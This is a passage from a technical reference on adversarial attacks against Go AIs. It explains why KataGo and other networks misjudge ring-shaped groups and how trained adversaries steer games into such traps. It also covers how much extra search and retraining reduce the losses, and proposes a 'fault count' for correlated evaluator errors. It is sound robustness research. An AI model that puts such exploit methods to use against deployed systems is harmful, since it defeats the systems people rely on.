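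These tests show that the closed ring matters, but not what the network computes when it sees one. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and a lack of examples led the network to a rule that fails on rings, but allowed that the details of this explanation might be wrong. However, KataGo has also misjudged a ring with one stone missing, and a count that simply followed connected stones would stop at the gap. Perhaps the network treats stones as connected when the opponent is unlikely to separate them, as a human player often would.

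### The same mistake at every leaf

A ring stays on the board until one side captures or breaks it. If most lines in the search end before the capture, nearly every leaf contains the ring, and the evaluator makes the same mistake at each one.

Suppose the program can play elsewhere (move A) or defend its ring (move B), and the search has given each move 400 visits. After A, the opponent can capture the ring, so the leaves are really worth 0.01, while after B they are worth 0.98. With the visits fixed, at least 392 leaf values would have to change before A had the higher average, so the preference for B looks extremely safe. But if the network wrongly evaluates the ring as alive, it may score all 400 leaves under A as 0.99. The program then prefers A, because B seems to waste a move on a group that is in no danger.

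The policy output comes from the same network, and Wu found that it also goes wrong on ring positions. The fault can therefore make the search neglect the moves that would reveal it, namely the defender's moves that save the ring and the attacker's moves that complete the capture. The earlier example with four wrong leaves showed how hard it is for a neglected move to recover.

KataGo's win estimates in games against the adversary fit this explanation. The adversary is a program trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the victim's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. One would expect this if the evaluator judges the ring correctly only when the search reaches positions where it has been captured.

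One of the games shows how long the mistake can last. The victim's estimate passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround the victim's stones at move 74 and took more than 100 moves to finish. Until move 189, the victim could have saved the ring with a straightforward move. The expert who analyzed the game thought even a player with a few months' experience might find it. Over that stretch, the victim made dozens of separate decisions with different search trees, but the same group was on the board in all of them.

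In some games the estimate swung back and forth between a likely win and a likely loss before settling on a loss, instead of changing in a single jump. The search had presumably begun to reach the capture in some lines while the network still misjudged the others.

The adversary's own network made slower and less confident predictions in these games. Training on games full of rings gave it an advantage, but it may still have had the same fault to some degree. In four of the ten losses that the expert examined, it missed a chance to capture a ring. The expert attributed this partly to its inaccurate model of how the victim would reply, but thought that misjudging the ring might also have contributed.

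### Inside the network

The same researchers looked for the fault inside KataGo's network by comparing the numbers it computes for a board containing a ring with those for a nearly identical board where the ring is broken. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

For a pair of boards that differed in one stone, the numbers were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in the pair built by hand. As a check, the researchers swapped a recent move in a position whose ring was already broken, so the swap did not affect it. The channels then showed nothing unusual.

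A later version of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions, also differed most from the victim in these channels when both networks were given the same board. The training therefore seems to have changed the part of the network that responds to rings.

It's less clear what the channels do. If they held a count of liberties, the difference would probably lie mainly along the ring, but it covered the board. They might reflect which player the network evaluates as ahead, which would be a result of the misjudgment rather than its cause. But they also differed in a pair of positions where the ring was safe and the victim was winning either way. The difference was fainter there, so the channels may respond to both the ring and its effect on the game.

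The versions of KataGo had begun to differ before layer 26, most clearly around layers 21 and 22, so the paper says the channels may not be the root of the problem. A stronger test would be to change the numbers in these channels directly and see whether KataGo then judges the ring correctly. The paper suggests intervening in the channels but doesn't report such a test.

### Other convolutional networks

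At least three other Go programs share this fault, so they can't be relied on to catch these mistakes in KataGo. Wu also gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, whose networks were trained independently of KataGo's, and all three misjudged them badly.

The adversary also beat some of these programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both playing at a level the researchers expected to be superhuman. These win rates are low, but the adversary otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs beat it. Its search also assumed that the opponent would move like KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. Wu thinks an adversary trained against either program would probably win consistently. Style could also explain some of the difference, since a program that tends to play other moves may form fewer rings.

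People have since found the weakness in more programs. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, lists Sai and the Chinese programs Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to the attack. Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, but they probably have the same general design as the others.

Networks trained separately don't necessarily make independent errors. If KataGo and Leela Zero both rate a ring as alive, their agreement is only weak evidence that it is, because they may have learned the same faulty shortcut from similar games.

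### Is convolution to blame?

The programs had two obvious features in common: convolutional networks and designs that relied on self-play training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the role of the convolutional networks by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. Each layer of a transformer lets every point draw information directly from every other point, so information doesn't have to travel from neighbor to neighbor.

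They trained the network only on its own games, for the equivalent of 563 days on one graphics processor. They estimated that, with 32,768 visits per move, it played at the level of the best humans. It also won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, where the stones of a ring are never far apart.

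*Vision transformer* lists ten randomly chosen games from the second match. The adversary won seven of them by between 61.5 and 121.5 points and lost the other three by between 100.5 and 267.5. Margins this wide suggest that the result of each game depended almost entirely on whether the trap worked.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause. Their result shows that convolution isn't necessary for the error, which rules out the most specific form of Wu's explanation. But a transformer might still learn to double-count. Even with access to every point, it has to learn which stones belong to the same group, and a shortcut that fails only on rings would be almost as useful to it as to a convolutional network. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer could turn out either way.

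Tseng and colleagues see self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and habits may never explore the positions that would expose its errors. A 2024 study by Ju, Wu and colleagues, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, suggests that self-play isn't a necessary cause either. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human amateurs on a Go server, one purely convolutional and the other alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers. Each network then played 720 games against the adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring.

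| Network | Trained on | Adversary tuned against it? | Ring there from the start? | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Its own games | Yes | No | 78% |
| Convolutional network | Human games | No | Yes | 70% |
| Mixed network | Human games | No | Yes | 24% |

The vision transformer's result isn't comparable with the other two because its adversary had trained against it and had to create the ring first. The two networks in Ju's study had the same training and the same test, so the transformer layers probably helped. An adversary tuned against the mixed network might still do much better than 24%.

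Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own the stones in the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. The mixed network's error was much lower, but still no better than the error of 1 it would get by predicting 0, the midpoint, for every stone.

The most important factor may be that rings are rare both in self-play and in games between people. Once a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games started from ring positions, its predictions for many of these positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu took this as evidence that the network had seen too few examples. But some kinds of ring position were harder to learn, and Tseng and colleagues could still train adversaries that beat later versions of KataGo with new kinds of rings.

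KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei's note *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It doesn't mention rings, and Tseng's results are a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the errors with them.

### Other faults that leaves can share

Networks repeatedly misjudge ladders as well as rings. In a ladder, one player chases a stone in a zigzag across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the chased stone escapes. To test whether their networks had learned to recognize this, Ju and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained a small extra output to predict the ladder's result from the network's internal numbers. The predictions were right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one, on a test set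 in which half the stones escaped. A ladder can stay unresolved for many moves, so a search may repeat the same misjudgment at many leaves, as it does with a ring.

Tseng's vision transformer also had trouble with the flying dagger, a complicated sequence of opening moves in a corner that earlier Go programs had misplayed. KataGo had learned to handle it from specially constructed positions, which the transformer's training didn't include. The professional Ryan Li beat the transformer after using the sequence to gain an early advantage. He agreed to avoid it in a rematch, which the transformer won. The transformer had learned only from its own games, so it can't have copied this weakness from another program.

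*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives a smaller example. In a problem where Black can survive by letting White capture several stones and then capturing in return, a network gave White a value of 0.99 out of 1. One move later, it still wrongly favored White, by 0.61, so both positions would have misled a search in the same direction. The researchers suggest that such sacrifices may be too rare in the training data.

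The evidence from chess is less direct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested six large language models as evaluators by giving them positions without pawns and then the same positions rotated 180 degrees. Rotating such a position doesn't change who is winning, but no model gave scores within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. Chess programs search with specialized networks rather than these models, and the test doesn't show whether a model's errors at neighboring leaves would be in the same direction.

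Averaging a program's estimates over several board orientations may partly cancel errors that depend on orientation. KataGo does this by default with its policy output. Averaging is unlikely to help with a cyclic group, which is a ring in every orientation.

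## Can an opponent lead play into the errors, and does more search stop it?

KataGo's trouble with large rings matters only if one arises, and an opponent who simply played well might wait a very long time for that. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports training a program that could produce such rings in game after game.

### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary's only advantage over an ordinary player is that it can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, though it can't see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program can attack it in the same way.

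The adversary learned much as KataGo did, except that it played against the victim instead of itself. It trained only on its own turns, because the aim was to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

The adversary also used a different search, which draws a reply at random from the victim's own policy output at each of the victim's turns. An ordinary search would favor the replies that hurt the adversary most. Suppose the adversary can either play a safe move that gives it a 30% chance of winning or set a trap. The trap gives it a 10% chance if the victim finds the right reply and a 90% chance otherwise. An ordinary search would value the trap at about 10% and choose the safe move. But if the victim's policy output gives the right reply a probability of only 5%, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the adversary sets it.

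This shortcut treats the victim as if it never searched. Another version simulates the victim's search at each of its turns, but a full simulation multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

A network that starts with random weights would lose almost every game to a strong version of KataGo. The researchers therefore began training the adversary against an early, weak version, and moved it to a later one each time it won more than half its games. When it reached the strongest version, from June 2022, they let the victim search and raised its visits in steps to 131,072. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had. Its training still used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, because games against a victim that searches take a lot of computation.

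An earlier adversary exploited a different fault. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed before removing them. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% at 8 visits. Simulating KataGo's search in full raised the win rate at 8 visits to 88%, but the adversary still won only 8% at 16 visits. Search works well here because KataGo has to look only two passes ahead to reach a leaf whose value comes from the rules and not from the evaluator.

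The researchers then barred the victim from passing while its moves could still matter and trained a new adversary, which learned to capture rings of stones.

### Weak play that beats KataGo

The ring-capturing adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then continue with the dan ranks. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played people, which may have lost it some games, but the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

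The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary won by playing better Go than KataGo, it would beat amateurs too, so its wins must come from something specific to KataGo.

Four simple strategies for playing strangely, such as making random moves around the edge of the board or copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, did not work well once KataGo used at least four visits. Against KataGo without search, the edge strategy won 45% of its games as White.

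A person can carry out the ring attack without querying the network. The team's Go expert learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS. The expert also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost any opponent.

One of the expert's games, against KataGo with 100,000 visits, shows how an opponent can steer a program that chooses its own moves. By move 36, the expert had placed a group of stones for KataGo to surround. By move 95, the expert had arranged the board so that closing the ring around that group was KataGo's best move. By move 122, the expert had surrounded the ring from outside, and at move 210 KataGo resigned. KataGo blundered only after forming the ring, by failing to defend it.

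### More search, fewer losses

The paper, published in 2023, reports these results for the June 2022 version of KataGo, with the adversary using 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits and much stronger than any human at 4,096. Increasing the search from 4,096 to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as much, raises KataGo's own win rate from 2.7% to 28%. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

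The drop from 82% to 72% could easily be chance with only 50 games at each setting, but the drop from 97.3% could not. An appendix to the paper gives 76.7% for ten million visits. The test may also understate how well a search of ten million visits can do, because the researchers ran it on 1,024 parallel threads to finish in a reasonable time, and a search with a given number of visits tends to be weaker when more threads share it.

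On the other hand, a better adversary would have won more. The adversary tested lost 9 of its 50 games against the victim searching with a million visits, and in 5 of those it had a winning position but let the ring escape. In all five, it found the winning move when its search simulated some of the victim's search, using between 10 and 100,000 visits. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate to 92%.

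The adversary gains little from searching more itself. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and using more may have made it worse.

### How far away is the capture?

More search could raise KataGo's win rate without correcting the misjudgment, since KataGo might form fewer rings or its moves might become harder for the adversary to predict. To rule out these explanations, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each, the Go expert picked the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and KataGo searched it again with more visits. A move counts as inconclusive if it only postpones the decision.

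| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The positions were the same each time, so the improvement must come from the search. But the games came from an older adversary trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, and the expert had chosen positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear.

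The researchers also took five positions from games that an adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits, again choosing KataGo's last chance to win in each game. With one billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. The sample is very small, and the positions are probably harder than average because a million visits had already failed in each. But they show that some of these traps are beyond any search a program could use in a real game.

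The difference is probably due to how long the capture takes, because the search starts to correct the mistake only when enough of its visits reach positions where the ring has been captured or is plainly lost.

Each additional turn before the capture makes it much harder for the search to find. If the search at every turn gives one visit in five to the move that leads toward the capture, a capture three turns away gets one visit in 125, and a capture eight turns away gets one in 390,625. Delaying the capture by two turns means the victim needs 25 times as many visits.

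The researchers measured the delay in 25 games that the older adversary won against KataGo using 1,600 visits and 25 that the final adversary won against KataGo using ten million. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture, including any delaying moves KataGo actually played. The delay averaged 6.36 moves in the first set and 8.36 in the second. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

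Six of the games in the first set had a delay of only three moves. When KataGo searched those six positions again, it failed in all of them at 5,000 visits, solved two at 50,000 and solved five at 500,000. It failed in the last one at a million visits but solved it at 2.5 million. Even a three-move trap can take a lot of search to solve, probably because the policy output also goes wrong on rings, so the search gives the key moves very few visits. None of the games against ten million visits had a delay shorter than five moves.

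The researchers conclude that the adversary learned to prefer longer delays as it trained against victims that searched more. But the pattern could also arise without learning if KataGo avoids the short traps at ten million visits, leaving only the long ones among the adversary's wins. The researchers argue that this effect can't be substantial because the adversary still won 76.7% of the games, though it could be larger than that suggests. Leaving the six three-move games out of the first set removes 24% of that set, about the share of games that KataGo won at ten million visits, and raises the average delay from 6.36 to 7.4, which closes about half the gap.

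Learning to delay the capture also can't fully explain the attack's success, because the adversary trained only against victims with up to 131,072 visits, yet won most of its games against a victim with ten million. Some rings evidently take so long to capture that an adversary doesn't have to learn by trial and error how far ahead a particular victim searches.

### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits.

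The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, or 17.5%. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo's recent networks. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from these games to the training in February, and by May the adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training. It formed a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

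Tseng's team also ran its own iterated adversarial training, starting from the June 2022 network. They trained the victim against the current adversary, then the adversary against the new victim, and repeated this nine times. The victim usually learned its defense quickly. After each round, it won most games against the adversary it had just trained against, as long as it used at least 16 visits. But the last adversary, which the victim had never faced, won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536.

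The nine rounds of attack took the equivalent of 5,114 days on one processor, compared with 282 for the nine rounds of defense, so the slow part of making KataGo safer was finding new attacks to train on. The training also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since the original June 2022 network beat the retrained one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

The team trained two more adversaries, separate from the nine rounds, to test the final victim further. Search stopped both almost completely. The table compares them with the attacks that search weakened less.

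| Victim | Form of the attack | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large oblong ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Ring around a very small group | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
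| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Ring with many stones one move from capture | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Ring, after passing on the first few moves | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The attack whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% ends with a short trap. The adversary threatens to cut the ring in two, and the victim connects it with a move that fills the ring's own last liberty. The adversary then captures the whole ring. A search only has to look two turns ahead to see this, so it makes sense that eight times as many visits nearly eliminated the losses.

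Tseng's team found another attack, one without a ring, that also weakened with more search. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it weakened faster at high visits than the ring attacks on the same network.

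It's hard to predict which attacks will keep working against more search. The adversary that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits had trained only against victims with up to 512, the same limit as the two that became less effective. Tseng's team suggests that the amount of training or the starting point may explain the difference, but one of the two less effective adversaries also had a late starting point.

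They also compared these results with the effect of search in ordinary play, by matching each victim against a copy of itself that had a fixed number of visits. The victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies. Yet an amateur could defend against any of the ring attacks in the usual way, by capturing the group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

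The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing networks of a larger design that month, but Tseng's team didn't test them because it would have had to adapt its software first. We therefore can't infer from these win rates how the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026, including the new transformers, fare. From 2022 to 2024, each retrained version resisted the old adversary but lost many games to a new one, so good results against old attacks wouldn't show that a newer network is safe.

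### Other attacks on programs that search

KataGo is not the only Go program vulnerable to such attacks. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar method and tested it on several programs, including versions of AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies* reports that their attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits, so search again reduced the losses but did not stop the attack. With 800 visits, AlphaZero probably played at a level between that of a top-300 professional and slightly above the best humans.

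In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed positions directly instead of reaching them through play. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that did not affect who was winning. They then looked for cases where KataGo chose a good move before the change but a losing one after it. They counted a game as a success if they found at least one such position in it.

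| KataGo's simulations | Games with a success, one stone | Games with a success, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

These figures come from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. They show that misjudged positions lie close to ordinary ones, but not that an opponent can reach them. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try, and Lan's team had no systematic way to lead a program into the bad ones. *Adversarial Policies* adds that the altered game record implies KataGo itself had just chosen one of the pointless moves. An opponent who could choose a move for KataGo would have much easier ways to win.

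Some of these errors came from the order of the moves rather than the stones on the board. KataGo's network also takes the most recent moves as input, and Lan's team found that it relied on them too much. When they averaged its policy output with its output for the same board with the recent moves in a different order, the success rate with one stone for the network without search fell from 84% to 58%.

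*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduces a chess search that seeks out positions an opponent will misjudge. It works normally at the program's own turns. At the opponent's turns, it stops updating after a fixed number of visits, then picks replies in proportion to the visits they already have. The program can therefore look far ahead while assuming that the opponent doesn't, much as the adversary in Go does.

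Joshi tested this in games that the program started without its queen, against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Win percentage, ordinary search | Win percentage, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program did worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. Deeper search modeled the opponent as making better replies, so the program avoided traps that the real opponent would have fallen into. An attacker therefore needs a good model of the opponent's mistakes, and without one, more search can weaken the attack.

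Joshi also let the program play ordinary chess against itself with this search, freezing the replies after only five visits. In one game, White could have kept the position level with a rook move but advanced a pawn instead. The network valued the resulting position at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost exactly even, but the true value was about −0.82, close to lost for White. One move later, the network's estimate dropped to −0.34. An ordinary search would have avoided the pawn move, so ordinary self-play would not have produced the position or corrected the error. Joshi suggests that training on such games could make programs harder to attack, but didn't test this.

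*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, September 2026) tested search as a defense in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Players can't see each other's hands, so Rubin's program guesses many possible arrangements of the hidden cards, tries its plans against each, and averages the estimates. Rubin trained a separate attacker against each of three frozen programs. The attacker trained against ByteRL, the game's champion, which doesn't search, won 90.1% of games. The attackers trained against Rubin's program won 61.9% when it considered 16 arrangements and 69.3% when it considered 64.

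Search probably explains part of this difference, but Rubin's program also had a different network from ByteRL's, and Rubin reports no attack on that network without search. Both versions that searched also knew which cards were in the opponent's deck. Each attacker had only one training run, so the higher figure for 64 arrangements doesn't show that considering more arrangements made the program easier to beat.

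Rubin reports high "leaf correlation" in this game, meaning that the winner seldom depends on the hidden cards. To measure it, Rubin picked two possible arrangements of those cards, played both games to the end, and checked whether the same player won. The test compares final results, not the evaluator's estimates, so the evaluator could be right about both arrangements or wrong about both. If anything, high leaf correlation makes a shared error harder to notice, because the estimates for different arrangements should agree even without one.

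## Can the count be changed so that a shared error counts once?

When KataGo misjudges a ring, a single mistake can corrupt hundreds of leaves, and the conspiracy number counts each of them as a separate error. The fault count instead counts the mistakes behind the wrong leaves. It is defined for this reference and is not an established measure, although computer scientists have studied closely related ones.

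1. List the faults the evaluator might have, such as misjudging large rings or misreading ladders.
2. Label each leaf with every fault that could push its value far enough in the harmful direction to matter.
3. Find the smallest set of faults that covers a whole conspiracy, so that every leaf in the conspiracy has at least one label from the set.

The fault count is the size of that set. A one-off error is a fault with a single leaf. If every leaf can also go wrong by itself, the fault count is never larger than the conspiracy number, and the two are equal when no two leaves share a fault.

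In the eight-leaf tree, the leaves are (5, 4) and (6, 5) under A and (2, 1) and (1, 0) under B. The program plays A, and the decision conspiracy number is 2. Suppose one fault makes the evaluator overrate both the 2 in B1 and the 1 in B2 as 6. B's value becomes 6, and the program plays B. The change still requires two wrong leaf values, but one fault produces both, so the fault count falls from two to one.

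| Leaves the fault affects | Decision conspiracy number | Fault count |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 2 | 2 |
| The 2 in B1 and the 1 in B2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both leaves of A1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both leaves of B1 | 2 | 2 |
| One leaf of A1, one of A2 and both of B1 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, the fault corrupts half the leaves, but the program still plays A because it has one good answer left to each reply after A, and the opponent can still refute B by going to B2. A fault that corrupts only two leaves does more harm if one of those leaves is under each reply to B.

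If no fault affects more than m leaves, the fault count is at least the conspiracy number divided by m. If one fault can affect 200 leaves, a conspiracy number of 200 guarantees only that at least one fault is needed. Similarly, k leaf-disjoint strategies protect a bound against k − 1 faults only if no fault affects leaves in more than one strategy.

The fault count, like the conspiracy number, is a worst-case measure. A fault that overrates the leaves under A and B equally still counts as dangerous, even though its effects would cancel out in practice.

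### Missing labels and hard computations

People can label a leaf only with faults that someone has thought of. Before the ring attack became known, a careful list of KataGo's weaknesses would have included ladders and the flying dagger, but probably not rings. Adding a label can only lower the count or leave it the same, so the count from known faults is an upper limit on the number of faults an opponent needs, whereas a guarantee of safety would require a lower limit.

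Computing the count is also hard, even with a complete list. Two leaves with the same label go wrong together, so the recursion counts the same fault twice, as it does when two lines of play lead to one leaf. Gao's proof for transpositions therefore applies here too. If we copy each shared leaf once for each parent and give the copies the same label, Gao's graph becomes a tree with labelled leaves, and finding the tree's exact fault count is NP-hard.

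Security engineers have the same problem with attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into steps. Some steps need all of their parts to succeed, others need only one, and a single action may serve several steps. In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when actions are shared this way. They can often still find an exact answer with a binary decision diagram, a chart that branches on one action at a time and merges branches where the remaining actions would have the same effect, though the chart grows exponentially in the worst case.

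The difficulty also appears in networks. Fast methods can find the smallest number of links that must be cut to separate two points, because it equals the largest number of paths between them that share no link. In the minimum label cut problem, which *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019) surveys, each link has a label, and removing a label removes all its links at once. According to *Hedgegraph Polymatroids* (2025), separating two given points with the fewest labels is NP-hard even if each label has only two links, and even getting close to the best answer is hard.

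The closest match to the fault count is the problem of turning on the output of a circuit of AND and OR gates by switching on as few inputs as possible. Each fault corresponds to an input, and each turn of the game to a layer of gates. *On the Approximability of Parameterized Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how the difficulty grows with the number of layers. With two layers, always taking the input that helps most gives a reasonably good answer. With four layers, as in a search four turns deep, even a rough approximation is hard to find when the true answer is small, under a standard assumption about which problems have fast solutions.

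These results rule out a method that is fast for every tree and every list of faults, but the cases of most interest are those where one or two faults are enough, and a program can try all of these. With 20 suspected faults, there are 20 single faults and 190 pairs, which take 210 runs of the ordinary recursion. In each run, the program treats the leaves with the chosen labels as free to change. If the conspiracy number drops to 0, the chosen faults can change the move by themselves. Otherwise, the result is the number of further leaves that must go wrong. The missing labels are a more serious problem than the computation.

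### How many independent leaves is an average worth?

A search that averages leaf values allows a correction that doesn't require anyone to name the faults. Suppose n leaf errors have the same typical size, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average of the n leaves is then only as reliable as the average of

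n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent leaves. This is the effective number of leaves.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation for yes-or-no answers, and the same steps work here. If each error has variance s², the variance of the sum of n errors is the total of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of k independent leaves has variance s²/k, and setting the two equal gives the formula for k.

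| Leaves | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.1, either 1,000 or a million leaves are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the earlier example with 100 leaves under B, independent errors left the average off by only 0.02. A correlation of 0.1 would raise that to about 0.07.

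Low correlations are hard to achieve even with evaluators from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. There is even less reason to expect independence among the leaves in a Go search, because their values all come from one network.

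### Why a measured correlation may not hold

The measured correlation between errors depends on which positions are sampled. Suppose that the evaluator misjudges each leaf 5% of the time, independently, except in one search tree in a thousand, where a ring makes every leaf wrong. Over all trees, the correlation between leaf errors is about 0.019, and 1,000 leaves are worth about 51 independent ones. That many may be enough against chance errors, but an opponent who can produce a ring in every game makes all 1,000 leaves wrong together every time.

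Measuring the correlation in the opponent's games might not reveal this, because correlation describes how errors vary together, and an error that is always present doesn't vary. If every leaf is wrong in every position tested, the correlation is undefined.

Experiments with language models show both problems. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared the failures of 14 models on the same examples. On clean inputs, the average overlap between two models' failures was 0.17, where 0 means no shared failures and 1 means identical failures. The average rose as high as 0.49 when the text, images and sound were corrupted.

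In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation between judges fell when it should have risen. They had ten judges choose the better of two answers, then reversed the correct answer for up to 20% of the pairs, choosing pairs where the judges most biased by answer order already supported the answer that would become wrong. With 20% reversed, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, yet the majority was wrong on at least 98.8% of the reversed pairs. This probably happened because one group of judges now failed where the others did not, which lowered the average correlation across all pairs of judges. An opponent who steers a game also looks for cases where one group of estimates fails, so a low average correlation offers little reassurance.

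### Leaves with a proven value

A fault in the evaluator can't corrupt a leaf whose value comes from the rules or from a proof, so such a leaf gets no labels. In the eight-leaf tree, proving the values of both leaves of B1 would be enough to stop the fault that affects B1 and B2, because the opponent could always go to B1 and B could never be worth more than 2.

Proof-number search can supply such proofs without an evaluator, but Go has too many moves to solve a whole board this way. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* examines programs that solve a narrower problem, whether a particular group can survive. A line of play ends when some of the group's stones would be safe even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. The solver then works backward and records the relevance zone, the part of the board on which the proof depends. The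 opponent's moves outside the zone can't affect the result, so the solver needn't search them one by one.

The better of the two solvers also stores the stones inside each zone as a pattern, so a proof found on one board applies to any board with the same pattern. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each on one graphics card. The version that matched only whole boards solved 68.

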